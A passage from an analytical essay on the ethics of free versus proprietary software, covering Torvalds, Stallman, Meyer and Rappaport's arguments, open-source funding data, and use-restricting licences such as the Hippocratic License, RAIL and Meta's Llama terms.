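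The exchange also gives pragmatists a reason to prefer copyleft. Torvalds says in *An interview with Linus Torvalds* that he has seen many projects with permissive licences fragment once they became commercially important, because companies made their own parts proprietary. Under the GPL, every company knows that its rivals have to follow the same rule.

Torvalds's description of the licence differs slightly from its terms. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer the source code to the people who receive it, but not to send improvements back to the original author. Torvalds thinks mainly of other developers, who usually get to see the code once anyone has distributed it, while Stallman thinks of the person who receives the copy. The difference doesn't matter for most programs, but it put them on opposite sides of the dispute over version 3 of the GPL, which restricts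 devices that block changed software.

### Stallman's reply

Stallman accepts that the open-source campaign has persuaded many businesses and individuals to use free software, and some of them to write it. But he argues that sooner or later a company will offer these people a more convenient proprietary program, and those who came for convenience will have no reason to refuse it. He thinks this has largely happened already, since nearly all GNU/Linux distributions add proprietary programs and present them to users as an advantage.

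The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Munich, which gave up its own version of GNU/Linux for Microsoft's products, may be an example, though cities change suppliers for many reasons. O'Reilly himself came to share some of the worry. His archive, *Open Source Software*, includes a report of a 2018 speech in which he warned that platform companies built on open source had lost their way. But companies have worked on Linux for decades without any moral conviction, and Torvalds's exchange explains why, since a company that left would have to pay for work that others now share. Self-interest can keep developers from leaving for a long time, but it is less likely to keep an ordinary user who only wants a program that works.

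Stallman's second objection is that power and reliability are virtues only in software that serves its user. Some open-source supporters proposed developing digital rights management software openly. If open development does produce better software, thousands of volunteers would make the restrictions harder to escape. Manufacturers would then install the software in devices that refuse modified versions, so the improvements would harm the devices' owners.

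Stallman also describes a software executive who spoke at a Linux trade show in late 1998. The executive said his company would never make its product open source, but might try "internal" open source by letting its support staff see the code and fix bugs. People in the audience told Stallman that the executive had missed the point, but Stallman thought the executive had understood open source perfectly. If the aim is better code, letting more employees read it is a sensible half-measure, even though the customers get no freedom.

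Stallman's main test is a proprietary program that good programmers have made powerful and reliable. He writes that a pure open-source enthusiast will be surprised that it works so well without open development, and will ask, "How can I get a copy?" A free software activist will admit that the program is attractive but refuse it, do the job some other way, and support a project to write a free replacement.

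Torvalds had given the first public answer at a 1996 conference sponsored by the FSF, where he said he was a fan of Microsoft's PowerPoint. Raymond remembered the remark as shocking, but Williams reports that many younger programmers thought it was just common sense.

A careful pragmatist could sometimes refuse the excellent program too, because its owner might raise the price, go bankrupt or drop the feature a customer needs most. The OSI's mission statement listed an end to this kind of dependence among the benefits of open source. The two camps disagree completely only when the program carries no such risk. For example, a pragmatist would have no reason to refuse a cheap, finished puzzle game that stores nothing the player will ever need again, but Stallman would still refuse it.

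Something close to the test case happened in the late 1990s. KDE, the first attempt at a free graphical desktop for Linux, relied on Qt, a proprietary library from Troll Tech. Qt's licence forbade changes, and a developer had to pay $1,500 to use it outside the X Window System. Many users wanted a desktop so badly that they overlooked these terms. Others started GNOME, a rival desktop, and Harmony, a free copy of Qt. Perens recounts that Troll Tech gave Qt an open-source licence once GNOME was winning praise and Harmony was nearly usable.

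So refusing to use a good program can lead its owner to make it free. Troll Tech had little to lose by freeing Qt, however, because most of its income came from the Windows and Macintosh versions. Perens, a co-founder of the OSI, was also among those who objected to Qt, so open-source supporters don't always behave like the pure enthusiast Stallman describes.

### Does open development make better software?

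Raymond tested his theory with public predictions in December 1998. He expected Linux to take over servers and data centres while Microsoft kept its hold on desktop computers, which is roughly what happened. He also expected Windows 2000 to be "either canceled or dead on arrival" because he thought Microsoft had lost control of its 60 million lines of code. Microsoft released it in February 2000 and businesses adopted it widely, so closed development could evidently cope with a very large program.

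Raymond himself recognized one reason for the uneven record. He wrote that programmers are good at designing for other programmers but poor at imagining what everyone else needs. Open development works best when a program's users can also repair it, which is much more true of web servers than of word processors.

A more basic problem is that most projects attract hardly any contributors. Hill argues in *When Free Software Isn't (Practically) Superior* that free software is sometimes unreliable, inflexible or just not very good, and that the open-source argument gives people no reason to use it in those cases. Hill draws on academic studies of SourceForge and Savannah, two sites where developers publish free programs. The median project on SourceForge had one contributor, and a project at the 95th percentile had five. Even among programs with several successful releases and frequent downloads,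 most were largely one person's work, so review by thousands of people can't explain their quality.

Other counts are similar. A study of the top 100 mature programs on SourceForge, excerpted in Linux Today's *Cave or Community*, found a median of four developers per program, and the most common number was one. RedMonk's *The size of open source communities and its impact upon activity* (2013) found that 87 per cent of projects had five or fewer code contributors in a year, and only 1 per cent had 50 or more.

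These figures count every project once, so a student's abandoned calendar has the same weight as Linux. The study of 100 programs also found that those with more developers got more downloads, so the software people use is probably more collaborative than the median project. (Popular programs may attract developers, rather than more developers making a program popular.) Proprietary software must have many failed projects too, but companies don't publish those for researchers to count. Hill's evidence refutes the idea that an open licence brings collaboration with it, but it doesn't show that collaboration fails where it occurs. Hill agrees that collaboration has clearly helped many of the most successful projects. Higgins (2010) argues in *Some thoughts on “When Free Software Isn't Better”* that the OSI's goals are things to work towards and shouldn't be assumed at the start.

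The evidence on adoption favours the pragmatists. Techdirt's *Academic Study Says Open Source Has Peaked* reports that researchers counted about 17.6 billion lines of open-source code at the end of 2018, in a study of more than 224,000 projects, though they also concluded that growth had peaked. Open-source tools have since become standard in AI. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) credits programming frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow with speeding up progress in the field.

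Economic value is harder to measure, because sales figures miss the many copies of these programs that are given away. Share prices are a poor guide. VA Research, by then called VA Linux, rose 698 per cent when it went public in December 1999, and Raymond's shares were briefly worth $36 million, but the price collapsed with the rest of the internet boom. Companies' use of their own staff is better evidence. Torvalds said in a 2021 interview, quoted by Slashdot, that corporate involvement had been "hugely important" to Linux and that large companies had taken an interest from its earliest days. A company that keeps paying programmers to improve something its competitors also use presumably finds the work worth the money.

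None of this isolates the effect of openness, because people also choose Linux because it costs nothing, runs their other software, or is already familiar to the people they might hire. The practical case for openness is strong for large shared programs that many companies need but few want to own, and weak for one-person projects.

Hill answers that even a clumsy free program has an advantage from its first day, because it respects its users' freedom. Bugs are then a reason to improve the program, not to switch to a proprietary one. But this can only persuade people who already think that a proprietary program wrongs its users, or at least that control is worth a good deal of inconvenience. Torvalds and the companies that pay for most of the work believe neither.

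## The case for developers' rights: is proprietary software unjust?

Torvalds doesn't care whether proprietary software is evil, but other critics of the free software movement argue that it isn't. Their position is older than the movement and began as a complaint about money. They hold that people who write a program may offer it on whatever terms they like, with or without the source code, and that buyers who accept those terms are not wronged.

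### Who pays for the work?

In 1975 Bill Gates, Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff wrote a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair, a computer sold mainly to hobbyists. The hobbyists copied the software for each other. Gates (1976) complained in *An Open Letter to Hobbyists* that fewer than one in ten Altair owners had bought it. The three programmers had spent most of a year improving BASIC and used more than $40,000 of computer time, but royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work.

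Gates called the copying theft, which is an argument about fairness. He also argued that copying would stop people from writing good software, and asked, "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?"

Programmers have since written a great deal of good software that anyone may copy, so the prediction was wrong as a general rule. But those programmers had to eat, and Bertrand Meyer asked who had been feeding them. Meyer designed the programming language Eiffel and had a commercial interest in a compiler for it. Meyer (2000), in *The Ethics of Free Software*, argued that "free" is usually the wrong word, because somebody has nearly always paid. He proposed labels that name the payer:

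- People write *donated* software in their own time, on their own equipment, while another job pays the rent. Meyer thought only this kind came close to deserving the word "free".
- *Taxpayer-funded* software comes from public institutions. His example was the GNU Eiffel compiler, whose developers at the University of Nancy drew a state salary whether or not anyone liked the product.
- Companies release *privately funded* software for publicity, to set a standard, or to pass the cost of maintenance to others.
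- *Sponsored* software, public or private, is what employees write on the employer's time or machines without having been told to. Meyer put Stallman's Emacs here, and noted that GNU itself began on MIT's computers.

Meyer resented being preached to by people on safe salaries. He wrote that nobody thinks it wrong to sell cauliflowers or lectures, and asked why it should be wrong to sell a program that its author risked a livelihood to write. Supporters of free software reply that a program costs almost nothing to copy. Meyer considered this a difference of degree, since a photocopier also reproduces a book cheaply, and most people still think authors deserve to be paid.

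This doesn't quite answer Stallman, who allows people to sell programs at any price. Meyer partly admits this when he adds that giving buyers the right to copy would destroy the business. The dispute is over whether the seller may forbid buyers to copy, study and change what they have bought. On that question the cauliflower comparison supports Stallman, because a greengrocer can't stop a customer from trying a new recipe or giving half to a neighbour.

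In *Why Software Should Be Free*, Stallman dismisses the claim "I put my soul into it, so it's mine" as emotional, because programmers routinely sign over all their rights to an employer for a salary. That doesn't refute the claim, since people can only sell what is theirs. His better argument comes from American law. The Constitution justifies copyright as a way to promote the progress of "Science and useful Arts", and the Supreme Court has said that the public benefit is the government's only interest in granting it. If that is right, an author's control over copies must be justified by its benefit to the public, and the case for developers' rights depends on incentives rather than property.

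Meyer also compares two imaginary products. F is free software with no warranty. P costs $50 and comes without source code, but it never departs from its specification, and the seller promises to pay for any damage if it does. Meyer thinks P is the more ethical product, and many people would surely rather depend on it. But the four freedoms don't forbid a warranty, so a third product, as reliable as P and as free as F, would be better than either. Meyer answers that nobody would pay for it. He supposes that making software this reliable takes $20 million, which investors will provide only if they expect a large profit.

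Meyer also attacked Raymond's enthusiasm for guns at length, and this took up much of the discussion when programmers came across the article in May 2000. On the Linux kernel's mailing list, von Brand (2000) pointed out that Meyer had warned against judging ideas by their supporters and then done so himself. Licquia (2000), on a Debian list, objected that Meyer treated disputed ethical claims as absolute truths and redefined "free" to suit himself. Joseph Carter (2000) called the article hypocritical. Others turned to Meyer's motives. Sutherland (2000) and the kernel developer Alan Cox noted his interest in a rival Eiffel compiler, and Coker (2000) said that free compilers had already displaced Eiffel. These last replies are as personal as anything in Meyer's article, and none of the six critics says who should pay for product P.

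Meyer's product later became free software. Team Eiffel's *Reactions to EiffelStudio going open source* (2006) reports that some small commercial developers said the move didn't help them, because they neither needed nor could afford the "Enterprise" package. Team Eiffel expected much of the new work to come from Meyer's students at ETH Zurich, a public university, which would make EiffelStudio partly taxpayer-funded by his own classification.

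### A harmless program, given away

Meyer defends developers in general. Rappaport (2018), in the *Philosophy & Technology* paper *Is Proprietary Software Unjust?*, tests the specific claim that distributing proprietary software is always morally wrong. Stallman's advice to do nothing rather than contribute to proprietary software seems to commit him to this claim, and to the view that a proprietary program is worse than no program.

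A universal claim fails if it has a single exception, so Rappaport looks for the case in which proprietary software does least harm. Many of the usual complaints, such as those about spying, sabotage or high prices, are about particular programs. The hard case is a useful program that costs nothing and has no malicious functions. Suppose a retired sailor writes a program that shows the tides in one harbour and lets anyone download it. It works offline and collects no data. He keeps the source code private and forbids people to copy or change the program. Has he wronged the people who use it?

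Rappaport finds three principles in Stallman's writings that might show that he has.

The first principle is that it is wrong to restrict other people's freedom. Rappaport first objects that people often give up a freedom for something they value more, as in a monogamous marriage, and that this isn't always wrong. Stallman himself accepts a limited copyright, under which the public gives up some freedom for a few years in return for more creative work. This raises the question of why a user may never make a similar bargain with a software developer.

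Stallman could reply that most users don't know what they are giving up. But an expert programmer who buys a proprietary program from another expert does know, and Stallman still condemns the sale.

The second objection is that the sailor hasn't taken any freedom away. Before he released the program, nobody could run, change or share it. Now people can run it. Stallman might answer that useful programs create dependence, and he has compared giving away proprietary software to giving children cigarettes. Rappaport doesn't find the comparison persuasive. He thinks a developer who withholds freedoms he could grant at no loss to himself is selfish, but isn't restricting anyone.

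This objection is strong, but it doesn't work for every program. A person who rescues a drowning stranger only in exchange for a year's wages also leaves the stranger better off, yet most people would still call that exploitation. A developer's power over users can also grow after they receive the program. If the tide program updated itself, the sailor could later remove a feature that fishermen relied on, and the republican complaint about living at another person's mercy would apply. It hardly applies to an offline program that he can no longer change. Rappaport's example therefore leaves out most of the power that Stallman's main argument is about.

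The second principle, usefulness, is that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. Once the tide program exists, releasing its source code would probably help some people and hurt almost nobody. Rappaport largely accepts this. Defenders of copyright reply that a rule letting authors keep some control produces more software in the long run, while Stallman thinks a society with only free software would be better off.

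If Stallman is right, the sailor has a duty to free the program, but only because he has a duty to do the most good he can, and few people think morality demands that much. Such a duty would turn every act of generosity into an obligation. It would also require programmers to publish useful programs they had written for themselves, which Stallman says they may keep private. Oddly, on his view, the sailor does nothing wrong if he keeps the program private but does wrong if he lets people use it without the source code, even though the second choice helps more people.

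The third principle, community, is that friends and neighbours should share. If sharing is a strict duty, it is as demanding as the previous principle and again conflicts with the right to keep a program private. If cooperation is good but not required, a proprietary program may promote it. Rappaport's example is a photo-sharing application whose licence hinders cooperation but which brings people together. Stallman also says that copying programs is as natural to programmers as breathing, but natural behaviour isn't always right, and some programmers prefer to work alone.

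Part of this argument does not apply to Stallman's narrower complaint about licences that make users promise not to give a friend a copy. But a friend who wants the tide program can download it from the sailor for free, so the promise deprives the friend of very little.

Rappaport concludes that none of the three principles supports the universal claim, unless we accept moral standards so demanding that Stallman doesn't consistently follow them. He suggests reading Stallman as trying to balance several values, including freedom, cooperation and happiness. On that reading, software freedom can't automatically outrank everything else, and a campaign against a worse form of oppression might have good reason to use a proprietary program. Rappaport also finds it strange that Stallman sees subjugation in a harmless download offered at no charge but says little against wage labour, which gives employers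 much more obvious power.

The argument seems right about the sailor, but we can learn less from it about the programs most people use, which are rarely offline, finished and free of charge.

### "Nobody made you accept it"

Raymond put the argument from consent most clearly, during a dispute in August 2001. O'Reilly had written that the most basic software freedom is the freedom to choose any licence for software you write. Bradley Kuhn and Stallman replied, in the first version of the GNU Project's essay on freedom and power, that this was a power over users and should be called "powerplay zero". Raymond (2001) answered in *Freedom, Power, or Confusion?* that Kuhn and Stallman seemed to want power over developers.

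Both sides could claim the word "freedom", so Raymond invented another, "flerbage". People have flerbage if they can be confident that nobody will take their life, physical property or time without their consent. Raymond argued that a proprietary licence doesn't reduce a user's flerbage, because the user can refuse it, but that a law against such licences would reduce the developer's, because the police could enforce it. He asked Kuhn and Stallman whether they would pass such a law if they could, and said that a "no" would end the dispute.

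People can think proprietary software is wrong without wanting it banned, so their unwillingness to use force against its developers doesn't show that it is just. The law also already uses force on the copyright owner's side. If a buyer gives a copy to a neighbour who makes further copies, the owner can sue the neighbour, who never agreed to the licence. Abolishing copyright in software would remove that force without using any against programmers, although it wouldn't make anyone publish source code.

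The movement also doubts that the consent is worth much. Stallman writes in *Is It Ever a Good Thing to Use a Nonfree Program?* that hardly anyone reads the licence agreements that come with most proprietary programs. Even those who do can't bargain, because each buyer faces the company alone and may need the program for work, while the company loses little if one buyer refuses.

This is a good reason to distrust the consent of ordinary users, but it doesn't apply to Rappaport's two experts or to a large bank whose lawyers negotiate every clause.

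### "You can go elsewhere"

Defenders of proprietary software argue that unhappy users can choose another product. O'Reilly thought the problem with Microsoft was its monopoly, not its proprietary licences. Kuhn and Stallman replied that "a choice of masters is not freedom", because a user who switches from one proprietary program to another still can't inspect or repair the new one.

The objection has become stronger as free software has succeeded. As Raymond pointed out in his reply, someone who dislikes Windows can now install GNU/Linux and have no master.

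But other people's choices can take the alternatives away. Suppose thirty parents in a school class each choose the same proprietary messaging program, which can't exchange messages with any other. The thirty-first parent must either install it too or miss the messages about school trips. The program becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Stallman's example, Skype, had this effect because its protocol was secret.

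The movement advises people to refuse, at least sometimes. The GNU Project's *Saying No to unjust computing even once is help* suggests declining to register for a meeting, or telling an organisation that you will deal with it by telephone instead of through its app. It argues that even one refusal helps and may inspire others. Such refusals may keep telephone lines open for people who won't use an app, but they don't help the parent much if the other thirty don't switch.

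Network effects don't make all proprietary software wrong either, since some programs, like the tide program, have none. For messaging programs, a rule requiring them to exchange messages with each other might be enough to restore the parent's choice, even if every program stayed proprietary.

### Incentives and toll booths

In his second argument, Gates asks who will write programs if people can't charge for copies. Stallman calls this threat a bluff. He says it omits a third possibility besides proprietary software and no software: free software that somebody pays for in another way.

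Stallman compares software to roads. A city could pay for its streets by putting a toll booth on every corner, but the booths would slow everyone down and cost money to run. He thinks it is better to raise the money elsewhere and let people drive. In his view, charging for copies obstructs the use of programs in the same way, and he describes three kinds of damage: fewer people use the program, nobody but the owner can adapt or repair it, and other programmers can't learn from it or build on it. A friend of his spent about six months at a bank writing a program much like one already on sale. The bank would have paid for the existing program's source code and adapted it, but the owner kept the code secret.

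To quantify the first kind of damage, suppose a program costs $1,000 to write and nothing to copy. It is worth $50 to each of 40 people and $10 to each of 60 others.

| | Value to users | Cost of writing | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at $30 a copy | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Free to copy, with other funding | $2,600 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Never written | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At $30, 40 people buy the program. Their $1,200 moves to the owner, so it doesn't change the total. The other 60 go without, which loses $600 of value and benefits nobody. This is Stallman's point, and it is correct once the program exists. But Gates is right if nobody provides other funding, because the choice is then between the first row and the third.

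Stallman admits that without copyright people would write less software at first, though he expects it to be more useful. He thinks many programmers would work for a modest living because programming is fun, and that the hope of getting rich has made them forget this. *Is unauthorized copying of software theft?*, an essay on computer ethics, observes that his claims about the harm of ownership, like his opponents' claims, rest on no data.

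Stallman may also concede more than he intended in the toll-booth argument. He says that a toll road isn't worse than no road, and that the three kinds of material damage can't reduce a program's value to zero. To get below zero, he adds what he calls psychosocial harm, which occurs when people who agree not to share come to see helping their neighbours as less important, and public spirit declines. He sets no limit on this harm and doesn't measure it. The claim that a harmless proprietary program is worse than nothing depends on this harm, and it is hard to believe that the tide program does that much damage to anyone's character.

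### How free software is paid for

There is now better evidence on whether the third possibility exists. Stallman expected the money to come from hardware manufacturers, universities, donations, and fees for teaching and adapting programs. Companies have turned out to be very important. Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, report a survey of 501 organisations that together put about $1.7 billion a year into open source. The researchers extrapolated this to about $7.7 billion a year for all organisations. About 86 per cent of the investment was the labour of employees and contractors, and the other 14 per cent was money given directly.

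These totals are rough because the survey went to the mailing lists of GitHub and the Linux Foundation, whose readers probably contribute more than most, and because many organisations couldn't say how many hours their staff had spent. But the figures for Linux itself support the same conclusion. At least 227 employers supported development of version 6.19 of the kernel. Intel's staff wrote 11.1 per cent of the changes and Google's 7.7 per cent. People known to be working without an employer wrote 3.9 per cent, and people whose employer was unknown wrote another 9.8 per cent.

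Companies that contribute to open-source software mostly do so out of self-interest. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, reports a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, 72 per cent of which contributed. One reason is that a company that keeps its changes to a program private has to fit them into every new release. The average organisation maintained 86 such private versions, each requiring about 60 hours of work per release. Respondents estimated that contributing returned 2.5 times its cost. Using open-source software returned 4.8 times its cost, and companies can use it without contributing, so they are still tempted to let others pay for its development.

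Meyer and Stallman were both partly right. Somebody does pay for most of this work, as Meyer said, and the payers don't need to own the result, as Stallman said. But companies pay for what they use themselves, such as kernels and server software, so they have little reason to fund a computer game or a tide table for one harbour. Some maintainers whose work they use also go unpaid, which is a serious problem of its own. And some of the payers earn their money from proprietary products. Microsoft's staff wrote 3 per cent of the changes to Linux 6.19, and Oracle's wrote 2.6 per cent. The figures therefore show that free software can attract billions of dollars while proprietary software also exists, but not how much software people would write if it didn't.

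### What is left if the universal claim fails

The sailor's program seems to be a real exception, so the claim that proprietary software is always unjust is probably false, but much of the movement's case doesn't depend on that claim. Rappaport agrees there are strong reasons to prefer free software, and even the sailor would have done better to publish the source code, since he would have lost almost nothing by it.

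A supporter of free software can also make a weaker claim about risk. The blog post *Reflections on Proprietary Software* (dave, 2019) concludes that proprietary software isn't inherently unethical but creates a power imbalance and "conditions ripe for exploitation". This fits the record of spying and remote deletion better than the claim that all proprietary software is unjust, because it doesn't imply that every developer has done something wrong.

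The risk also varies from program to program. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argue in *Free, Source-Code-Available, or Proprietary* that different categories of software raise different ethical concerns, and that most earlier discussions treated them all alike. A program that counts votes or decides who receives a welfare payment has power over people who never chose it, so neither consent nor the freedom to switch can justify keeping its workings secret. The same objection applies less strongly to a messaging program that a whole town depends on, and hardly at all to a puzzle game that people buy once and play offline.

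Douglas examines the argument, which he attributes to Stallman and the lawyer Eben Moglen, that owning software does enough social harm to justify prohibiting it. Supporters of a ban would need to show that this harm outweighs the loss of software that people would stop writing, and nobody has measured either. The weaker claims against proprietary software can still support a rule that public agencies buy only free software, or a personal decision to avoid proprietary programs where possible, but they don't support telling the sailor that he should have kept his program unreleased.

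## The case for licences that forbid harmful uses

Some critics of the free software movement worry less about developers and users than about the other people a program affects. Suppose a programmer publishes a free face-recognition program, and a police force uses it to identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration. The police have all four freedoms, but these do nothing for the demonstrators, who never chose the program. These critics want programmers to forbid such uses in the licence, which means giving up freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

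### Does the author share the blame?

*An Ethical License for Open Source Projects*, an early text from the campaign for licences that forbid harmful uses, says that developers have "divorced themselves from the consequences of the code that we write". It notes that the same GPS software guides you to a restaurant and directs military drones to their targets.

Supporters of these licences argue that people who knowingly help with a wrong are partly responsible for it. A free licence lets everyone use the program for any purpose, even though its author can foresee that some people will use it to do harm and could have refused them permission. The Organization for Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL3)* adds that traditional open source wrongly assumes that technology is neutral.

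Stallman answers that someone may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but we wouldn't let the pen's manufacturer control what people write. This comparison is convincing for a text editor, but less so for a program built to pick faces out of a crowd. Stallman partly allows for the difference. He says that developers influence how people use a program when they choose its features, and that they needn't write features that mainly serve activities they disapprove of. So he also thinks developers have choices to make about harm, but only before they release the program. This advice is harder to follow with a language model, because its developer doesn't pick its abilities one at a time, and a model that can write a polite letter can usually write a threatening one too.

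### The Hippocratic License

The Hippocratic License, the best-known licence of this kind, came out of a protest. In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a company whose software manages servers, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Vargo took down some code that Chef's customers relied on. Chef put a copy back up, as the code's free licence allowed. Coraline Ada Ehmke, who had written the Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct for software projects, published the Hippocratic License the same month. She became a leading figure in what its supporters call the Ethical Source movement.

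Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v1.1* began with the usual words of a permissive licence. *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021), written by Sameeul Haque of the Corporate Accountability Lab, is much longer. It forbids killing, slavery, torture, discrimination, arbitrary detention and other abuses. Most of these prohibitions come from human rights treaties and declarations. It also requires equal pay for equal work and reasonable limits on working hours. Authors can add optional modules that, for instance, exclude armies or fossil fuel companies.

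These conditions cover the licensee's conduct even when it has nothing to do with the software. One clause says the licensee shall not "Interfere with Workers' free exercise of the right to organize and associate". Suppose a furniture shop uses a small program under this licence to display dates on its website, and then sacks three warehouse workers for starting a union. Once somebody notifies the shop of the violation, it has 30 days to put things right or lose its rights to the program, even though the program played no part in the sackings. If a court finds that the shop broke the clause, the shop loses those rights at once.

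The shop also accepts a duty of care towards people affected by its suppliers. If the firm that makes its tables, rather than the shop itself, sacks the organisers, the licence is meant to let those workers sue the shop. The Organization for Ethical Source says no other ethical open-source licence gives victims a way to enforce it.

Such broad terms could put pressure on a company that depends on hundreds of small programs. They also exclude people nobody would call abusers. The law enforcement module bars anyone who provides goods or services to a local, state or federal law enforcement agency, so a café that delivers sandwiches to a police station couldn't use the program to print its menus.

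The organisation says its licence deliberately breaks the Open Source Definition. Adoption has been fairly limited, according to *‘Ethical Source’*, a page in The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers.

### Use restrictions on AI models

AI researchers had a similar idea slightly earlier. The first licence from the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, a volunteer group, was the *Responsible AI Source Code License*, dated 12 February 2019. The group's website gives surveillance and crime prediction as examples of uses it wants to restrict.

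In August 2022, BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, adapted that model's licence into a general one called Open RAIL-M (BigScience, 2022). Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that the GPL became general in the same way, starting from separate licences for Emacs and other programs. Under an Open RAIL licence, people may use, change and share a model without paying royalties, but they must obey a list of restrictions and pass the list on with any changed version. This is copyleft's method, but it applies to restrictions as well as permissions. The restrictions are narrower than the Hippocratic License's because they cover only what people do with the model, so a company that sacked its union organisers could still use BLOOM.

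Meta's licences for its Llama models combine commercial terms with an acceptable use policy that forbids harassment, among other uses. The licence for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. For the multimodal models in Llama 4 (those that handle images as well as text), Meta granted no rights to people or companies based in the European Union, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Meta advertised Llama as open source, although its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* calls the model "proprietary".

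According to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Llama 3 licences deny freedom 0 and break two conditions of the Open Source Definition by discriminating against some users and restricting fields of endeavour. Stefano Maffulli of the OSI justified those conditions on practical grounds in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*, saying that nobody can know beforehand what people will need the software for.

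The FSF reached the same verdict on Llama 3.1 in January 2025. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), it objected that Meta was claiming powers that only elected governments should exercise, through legislation. In April 2026 it called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical too. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's further complaint that the licences don't require developers to release training inputs, settings or source code. A developer can therefore forbid harmful uses while keeping most of the control over the model.

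The Llama licence's limit on large companies protects Meta from its rivals rather than preventing harm, so people who support RAIL don't need to defend it.

### The FSF's defence of freedom 0

The movement's main reply is Stallman's 2012 essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He begins by saying that freedom 0 exempts nobody from the law. Someone who commits fraud with a free spreadsheet is still guilty of fraud, so a licence condition against fraud adds nothing.

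Stallman argues that a condition against torture would be worse than redundant, because states often condone torture and a developer can enforce a licence only through the state's courts. American courts have dismissed torture victims' lawsuits on the grounds that their treatment was a national security secret, and he expects they would dismiss a software developer's lawsuit too.

He also doubts that copyright can control lawful private activities, and would be sorry if it could, because publishers might then set conditions on how readers use the information in a book.

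Software authors also disagree about what counts as harm. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using software to hurt animals with a spinal column. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He also isn't a pacifist, and has backed efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software. Other authors might forbid stem cell research or drawings of Mohammad. Each would be making rules for people who had no say in who made them, which Stallman called undemocratic in a 2023 talk covered in FOSS Force's *Richard Stallman Talks Red Hat, AI, and Ethical Software Licenses*. He said democratic countries may legitimately ban harmful uses such as deepfakes, but a program's author may not.

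Conditions from different programs would also accumulate. Stallman imagines programs that nobody may use for pigs, or for any vegetable except spinach. Suppose your accounting system depends on 300 components by different authors, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying a condition that rules out your business. The chance that you can use the whole system is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Stallman thinks most people would give up checking and use proprietary systems.

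The Hippocratic License makes this worse because authors can adjust it. Version 3.0 has sixteen optional modules, which allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different licences. One module is a copyleft rule requiring changed versions to keep exactly the same conditions. If one author combines it with the ban on armies and another with the ban on fossil fuel companies, it seems nobody may publish a merged version of their programs. Other campaigners have written their own licences. *Licenses and compatibility*, a page from the free GNU/Linux distribution Trisquel, lists an early Hippocratic License as nonfree alongside the Anti-Capitalist Software License and the Anti-996 License, which targets excessive working hours.

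The problem looks smaller for AI models, partly because people seldom combine 300 of them in one system, and partly because their licence conditions are more alike. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues found in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) that most AI licences with use restrictions draw on a list of about 25 clauses. For example, the BigScience, Meta and Google licences all restrict harassment, though in different words.

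Stallman's objections, that such a licence is too weak to stop anyone and that it gives its author too much power, can both be true even though they seem to conflict, because they can apply to different users. A secret police force will ignore a clause against harmful uses, but a hospital's lawyers will read it and may tell the staff to avoid the program if the wording is unclear. If so, the clause mainly restrains people who were unlikely to do harm.

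A reader of FOSS Force's report objected that Stallman's reasoning would make the GPL illegitimate, since it also imposes conditions. The reader overlooked that the GPL's main condition applies when you give copies to other people, while a use restriction applies to what you do with your own copy.

### When the law is slow or absent

Supporters of use restrictions reply that legislators take years to act and often know little about the technology. The European Union's AI Act forbids predicting, purely from people's profiles or personality traits, that they will commit crimes, but that ban took effect in February 2025, six years after the first RAIL licence. The act also doesn't apply to military systems. Supporters see licences as a supplement to the law, especially until it catches up.

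Sometimes the government itself does the harm. Stallman's torture example is a problem for his argument because a state that tortures people is unlikely to pass and enforce a law against it. A licence might at least deter the state's private suppliers, who have more to lose from a copyright lawsuit, although Stallman expects businesses with powerful lobbies to find legal excuses too.

The Organization for Ethical Source also answers the charge of private lawmaking by saying that its standards come from international agreements that the vast majority of nations accept. That answer works for the bans on slavery and torture but not for the optional modules, one of which excludes every company that the campaign for a boycott of Israel has named as a target. Even where the standards are agreed, the author chooses the penalty.

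Programmers who object to a lawful use can resist it without a licence that forbids it. The licence on Vargo's code allowed any use, but after Vargo protested and Chef's employees complained, Chef announced that it would not renew the immigration contract.

### Do the clauses change what people do?

The best figures come from McDuff and colleagues, who examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence. The researchers report that 12.1 per cent of models carried use restrictions and 61.5 per cent had an open-source licence. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 per cent of all 1.7 million would be more than the number that had a licence. Nearly 80,000 models therefore had use restrictions.

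The researchers describe adoption as growing, but they also cite an earlier study in which the share rose from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20 per cent within 18 months. If the two studies counted the same way, the share with use restrictions has since fallen, even if more models now carry them.

They also studied their own website, which helps developers write such licences and produced 308 in 14 months. Developers often chose clauses against deception and malware, and seldom those about death or injury. These choices show what developers worry about, but not whether any user obeyed the clauses.

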